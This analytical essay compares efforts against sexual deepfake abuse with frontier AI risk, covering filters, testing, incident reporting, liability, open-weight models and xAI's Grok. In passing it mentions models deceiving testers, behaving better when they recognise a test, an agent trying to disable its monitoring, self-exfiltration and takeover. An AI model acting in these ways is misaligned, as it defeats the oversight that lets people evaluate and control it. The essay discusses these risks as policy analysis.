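An image generator's training data partly determines what it can make. Ding and colleagues mention an undressing app from 2019 that couldn't produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. Developers can therefore make abuse harder by removing sexual images before training, but they can't rule it out, because a model trained on images of nude adults and clothed strangers can combine the two. To be thorough, a developer would have to remove all nudity, including paintings and medical photographs.

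The equivalent for frontier risk is to remove technical papers on making viruses more dangerous from the training data. That might hinder a would-be terrorist, but it would do much less to prevent loss of control. A system may learn to deceive its testers because deception earned it higher scores in training, and deleting documents doesn't remove that incentive. The two kinds of filtering share some software for searching huge datasets, but removing nude photographs doesn't keep virology out of a model.

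The two problems overlap more when it comes to refusals and output checks. People who want nude pictures of a stranger and people who want a recipe for nerve gas can use similar tricks to get past a chatbot's restrictions. Ding and colleagues cite reporting on a Telegram channel where thousands of users worked on getting past Grok's restrictions. A company that studies those attempts will learn something about protecting its language models too.

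But the two problems need different standards of success. A filter that stops 95 of every 100 attempts to make a sexual deepfake prevents most of the harm, since each picture hurts mainly the person in it. If the same filter lets five of every 100 people get help with a pandemic virus, those five may be enough for a disaster. The checks also need to be different, because a picture of a woman in a bikini may be fine or abusive depending on whether she agreed to it, while instructions for spreading a virus are dangerous regardless.

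Loss of control can begin without a user's request. Output checks can still help if they cover an AI agent's actions, for example by stopping it from copying itself to an outside computer, but a nudity detector can't do this.

### Tests and incident reports

Testing an image generator for this abuse is fairly simple. A tester can use photographs of consenting volunteers in a thousand requests and count how many produce sexual images. The main difficulty is testing every way to access the model, because a restriction on one doesn't necessarily apply to the others. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), a review by a group that advises parents, examined Grok's app, website and X account separately.

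Testers of frontier models also have to cover every route, but their task is harder because some recent language models can distinguish tests from real use and may behave better when tested, which image generators don't do. Even a year of testing nudity filters would teach someone little about how to examine such a model. The company could still reuse its procedure for stopping a release after a bad result, if it has one.

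Incident reporting seems useful to both sides. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *Grok 4 AI Criticized for Biased and Harmful Outputs* (2025) records antisemitic messages from xAI's chatbot as an incident because they had already harmed communities. Records of past harm work well for sexual deepfakes because there are thousands of cases to learn from.

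Frontier AI researchers can't learn about extinction from past cases, so they need reports of near misses, such as an agent that tried to switch off its monitoring during a test. Outsiders seldom hear about these unless the company tells them. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh wants near-miss reports to use shared categories for the underlying causes. Shared categories could also help people working on deepfake abuse, though the two fields would need different rules on secrecy. Deepfake reports have to leave out the victim's name and pictures, while weapons reports have to leave out how the user obtained the instructions.

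### Liability and open-weight models

Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 American state laws on sexual deepfakes and found that only five explicitly target technology companies or tools. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the maker of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make the abusive material. The Arkansas approach would extend more easily to catastrophic risks from frontier AI, because a court can ask whether any developer took reasonable care. Tennessee's approach would not cover a model that escapes control, because developers don't design models to do that.

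Even the Arkansas approach has limits. A woman who sues over a deepfake can collect damages if she can find out which company's model made it, though Ding and colleagues note that nudify apps don't say which models they use. But after an extinction nobody would be left to sue, and a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer before it had paid their families. A company that can't pay for the worst outcome has too little reason to prevent it. Frontier risk therefore also needs rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as mandatory testing.

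Preventing deepfake abuse and preventing catastrophe differ most in which open-weight models they require limiting. Ding and colleagues report that model-sharing sites host almost 35,000 versions of open-weight image models made for deepfakes, most of them for sexual images. When one site banned models that depict real people in April 2025, users moved more than 5,000 of them to another site. These models are already public, and many will run on a good home computer, so stopping the release of next year's most powerful language model would do little for deepfake victims.

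A rule to reduce frontier risk has to target future releases, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. It would apply only to models above some level of capability, so it would not cover the image models used to make deepfakes.

Some of the most promising work against deepfake abuse has almost no counterpart in frontier AI safety. In 2026 a watchdog group found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times, and both companies removed dozens after press coverage. Another audit found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of 85 nudify websites. NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexual deepfakes. Pressure on app stores and web infrastructure companies could prevent a lot of abuse, but an AI company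 can build a dangerous system without putting it in an app store.

### The brand safety objection

After xAI released the language model Grok 4 in July 2025, members of a forum for AI safety researchers discussed a report that it would answer dangerous requests with little resistance, including one for self-harm instructions. One commenter asked people to stop confusing brand safety with the causes of existential risk. The argument ran roughly as follows:

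1. How dangerous a system is, if a company builds it with today's methods, depends mainly on how capable it is.
2. Any model will produce hideous text before its developer trains it not to. That extra training hides the text without making the model much less capable.
3. The training therefore has almost no bearing on whether a later version could disempower everyone.
4. A company isn't negligent towards a risk if it skips a measure that doesn't reduce that risk.

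The commenter suspected that such training might even do slight harm, because researchers hope to use some models to supervise others, and a model that never refuses a request could be more useful for that. But the commenter wasn't sure, since a model that consistently avoids harmful output might also make fewer errors as a supervisor.

The argument that preventing deepfake abuse doesn't help prevent catastrophe is convincing about loss of control, because a nudity filter does nothing to stop a system that can outwit the people running it. The argument is weaker about misuse, because a capable model that reliably refuses to help with a weapon is less dangerous than an equally capable one that doesn't. Deepfakes would still be important if the argument were right, but people should work to prevent them for the sake of the women in the pictures rather than to prevent catastrophe.

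Another commenter replied that xAI had said that Grok 4's safeguards, rather than a lack of ability, kept it from helping with biological and chemical weapons, and that the model robustly refused harmful requests. If the safeguards didn't work, xAI had tried to do something basic and failed, and either hadn't noticed or wasn't telling the truth. The commenter agreed that it would have been a better sign if xAI had openly dismissed such safeguards as theatre. On this view, the failure matters because outsiders often have to take a company's word about its more dangerous models.

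### Does the Grok image episode support the reply?

The reply concerns safeguards that a company claims to have, so it doesn't clearly apply to the first two weeks of the Grok scandal. PPC Land reports that the chatbot generated the early admission of "lapses in safeguards" in response to a user's prompt, so the admission isn't a company claim. Chatbots usually apologise when asked, so the apology doesn't show what xAI believed about its product.

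The reply applies much better to events from 14 January 2026, when X promised that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The abuse on X fell a good deal that month but continued into March, so X did not fully keep its promise.

A developer's failure to prevent deepfake abuse is evidence that it is careless about frontier risk only if companies that are careless about one tend to be careless about the other. Nobody has measured the relevant rates, but suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer is careless about frontier risk, and that 60% of careless developers would fail at a deepfake safeguard, compared with 20% of careful ones. A failure would then raise the chance that the developer is careless from 50% to 75%. If both groups failed equally often, as the brand safety objection suggests, the chance would stay at 50%.

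A company might allow sexual images because they attract customers and still guard carefully against the use of its model for weapons, so allowing them isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness about catastrophe. However, Common Sense Media found that Grok also had weak safeguards on violence and mental health. It described the company's record as a "pattern of disregard for child safety" and rated Grok "Unacceptable" overall.

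More direct evidence about xAI's approach to frontier risk is also unflattering:

- xAI signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 that included openness about risk assessments, but Fortune (2025) found that it had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests.
- Its later safety framework allowed a model to lie in up to half of the cases on an honesty test called MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critic's review, objects that this test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The same critic calls xAI's weak protection against misuse disappointing but "much less important".
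- A former engineer, Devin Kim, says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, reports that his concerns included both discrimination and the spread of information about weapons of mass destruction. A court has yet to decide whether his account is true.

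When a company has published details of its safety work, the bikini pictures tell readers little more about catastrophic risk. Deepfake failures are more informative about companies that publish nothing, because outsiders can count them within days. A journalist can find out in an afternoon whether an image generator will digitally undress volunteers in photos, but can't check a company's private tests for deception.

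### Decisive and accumulative risk

Present harms might also matter to frontier risk more directly, by making a catastrophe more likely. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk comes from one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds through many smaller disruptions, which weaken society's ability to recover until some shock causes a collapse it can't reverse.

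Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes and tailored propaganda have made it hard to agree on facts, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and fake news hampers every attempt to restore order. Governments busy with crises at home can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

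One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Covid-19 shows that damage can spread quickly, but not that it would be permanent, and most economies recovered within a few years. The scenario also depends on a cyberattack that would count as a frontier risk by itself. Without that attack, the world of 2040 would be grim but might well avoid collapse.

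Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this difficulty is a reason to monitor them better. A decisive risk calls for central controls on advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons, while an accumulative one calls for many specialised bodies that share their findings, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system.

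In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue more modestly that current and near-term AI could be an "existential risk factor", a term they borrow from the philosopher Toby Ord. Such a factor may not itself be an existential catastrophe, but it makes one more likely or harder to deal with. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

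They describe several ways existing AI could lead to such catastrophes. An AI arms race could raise tensions between nuclear powers. Misinformation on social media could make people refuse vaccines in a pandemic worse than Covid-19. In their comparison, rivalry between states looks most important because it affects five of the six sources of risk they consider. They call such comparisons "speculative at best", which is fair, because counting the ways AI could lead to catastrophe doesn't show how much risk each one adds.

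Their account only partly favours work on present harms, because they also note that an urgent problem can draw attention away from slower dangers, as some writers feared Covid-19 would do with climate change and nuclear weapons.

### Do sexual deepfakes fit either route?

Sexual deepfakes clearly aren't a decisive risk, and they don't fit the accumulative kind well either. Both papers discuss deepfakes mainly as a threat to public knowledge. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worry about convincing false stories and about the "liar's dividend", which lets a guilty person dismiss real evidence as fake. Kasirzadeh adds that not all social risks have existential implications.

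Someone could argue that preventing deepfake abuse helps prevent catastrophe in other ways. Sexual deepfakes may drive women out of politics, which could leave governments less able to handle a crisis. A foreign agency might also use them to blackmail someone with access to a dangerous AI model. Both are possible, but the studies of victims don't show how many women leave politics or how much their leaving weakens a government's response to a disaster. Blackmail with deepfakes should also become somewhat less effective as people learn how easy they are to make.

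Even if these routes are real, they aren't specific to sexual deepfakes. Someone worried about a gradual collapse would do better to work on attacks against power grids, rivalry between nuclear states or fake news in a pandemic, which all have shorter and more plausible routes to catastrophe. If campaigners justify work on sexual deepfakes by their contribution to existential risk, that justification will fail as soon as someone compares the problem with these alternatives.

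Justifying work on deepfake abuse by its effect on catastrophic risk also undervalues the harm to victims. A schoolgirl whose classmates have shared a fake nude picture of her is entitled to help whether or not her case affects the stability of civilisation.

### Cooperation without agreement

People can support the same rule without agreeing on why it is good. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. Judges, for example, can agree that a defendant should win but disagree about which legal theory explains why.

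Bristow and colleagues think AI policy has room for such agreements. They say a root disagreement between AI ethics and AI safety is over how likely AI systems are to escape human control. But people in both fields worry about competition between companies and weak accountability, and support many of the same policies. They also tend to think that design flaws will be harder to fix later. Bristow and colleagues value people who hold views from both camps, because they can explain each side's concerns to the other. People from several camps signed the 2024 open letter on deepfakes, which was an agreement of this kind.

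Kasirzadeh proposes a more detailed common programme. Developers of systems that affect people's safety or rights would have to test them against deliberate attacks. "Safety science courts" would audit models, try to reproduce companies' results and publish warnings, much as drug safety committees do. Public money would pay for open-source tools that help smaller developers and regulators look inside models and monitor them after release.

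One objection is that fixes for today's systems won't work on a superintelligent one. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps, and that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict rules after decades of learning from failures. The comparison has a serious weakness, because engineers could learn from crashes that killed a few hundred people at most. If the first complete loss of control over AI is permanent, there will be no chance to improve the rules afterward.

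The argument that preventing deepfake abuse also helps prevent catastrophe is stronger for institutions than for technical fixes. Testing image generators won't teach an auditor how to control a superintelligence. But the auditor's legal right to inspect a model and delay its release could apply to both problems. Governments can create that power now, citing harms that everyone recognises, and hire different experts as the models change.

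### When the remedies conflict

Cooperation is harder when a measure that helps with one problem makes another worse. Someone who fears that terrorists will alter a powerful model wants its developer to keep the weights secret. A researcher who studies bias may want those weights public, to find out why the model ranks some applicants lower. Secrecy also concentrates control of AI in fewer companies. Bristow and colleagues list both that concentration and the danger of open models among the questions that divide the field. Giving approved researchers supervised access would meet some of these needs, but the company or a government would decide whom to approve.

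Disclosure causes a similar conflict. After a filter fails, a deepfake victim's lawyer will want to know exactly how users got past it. If the same trick makes a language model explain how to build a weapon, publishing the trick could be dangerous. A court could let the lawyer and an independent expert read the details in private.

The two goals conflict most awkwardly over surveillance. Checking the identity of everyone who uses an image generator and scanning the pictures people send each other would help the police catch abusers. But it would also create the kind of monitoring that appears in Kasirzadeh's scenario, and that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen fear could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. A less intrusive rule would make companies check the pictures their own generators produce, without reading private messages, but it would miss pictures that people make at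 home with open-weight models.
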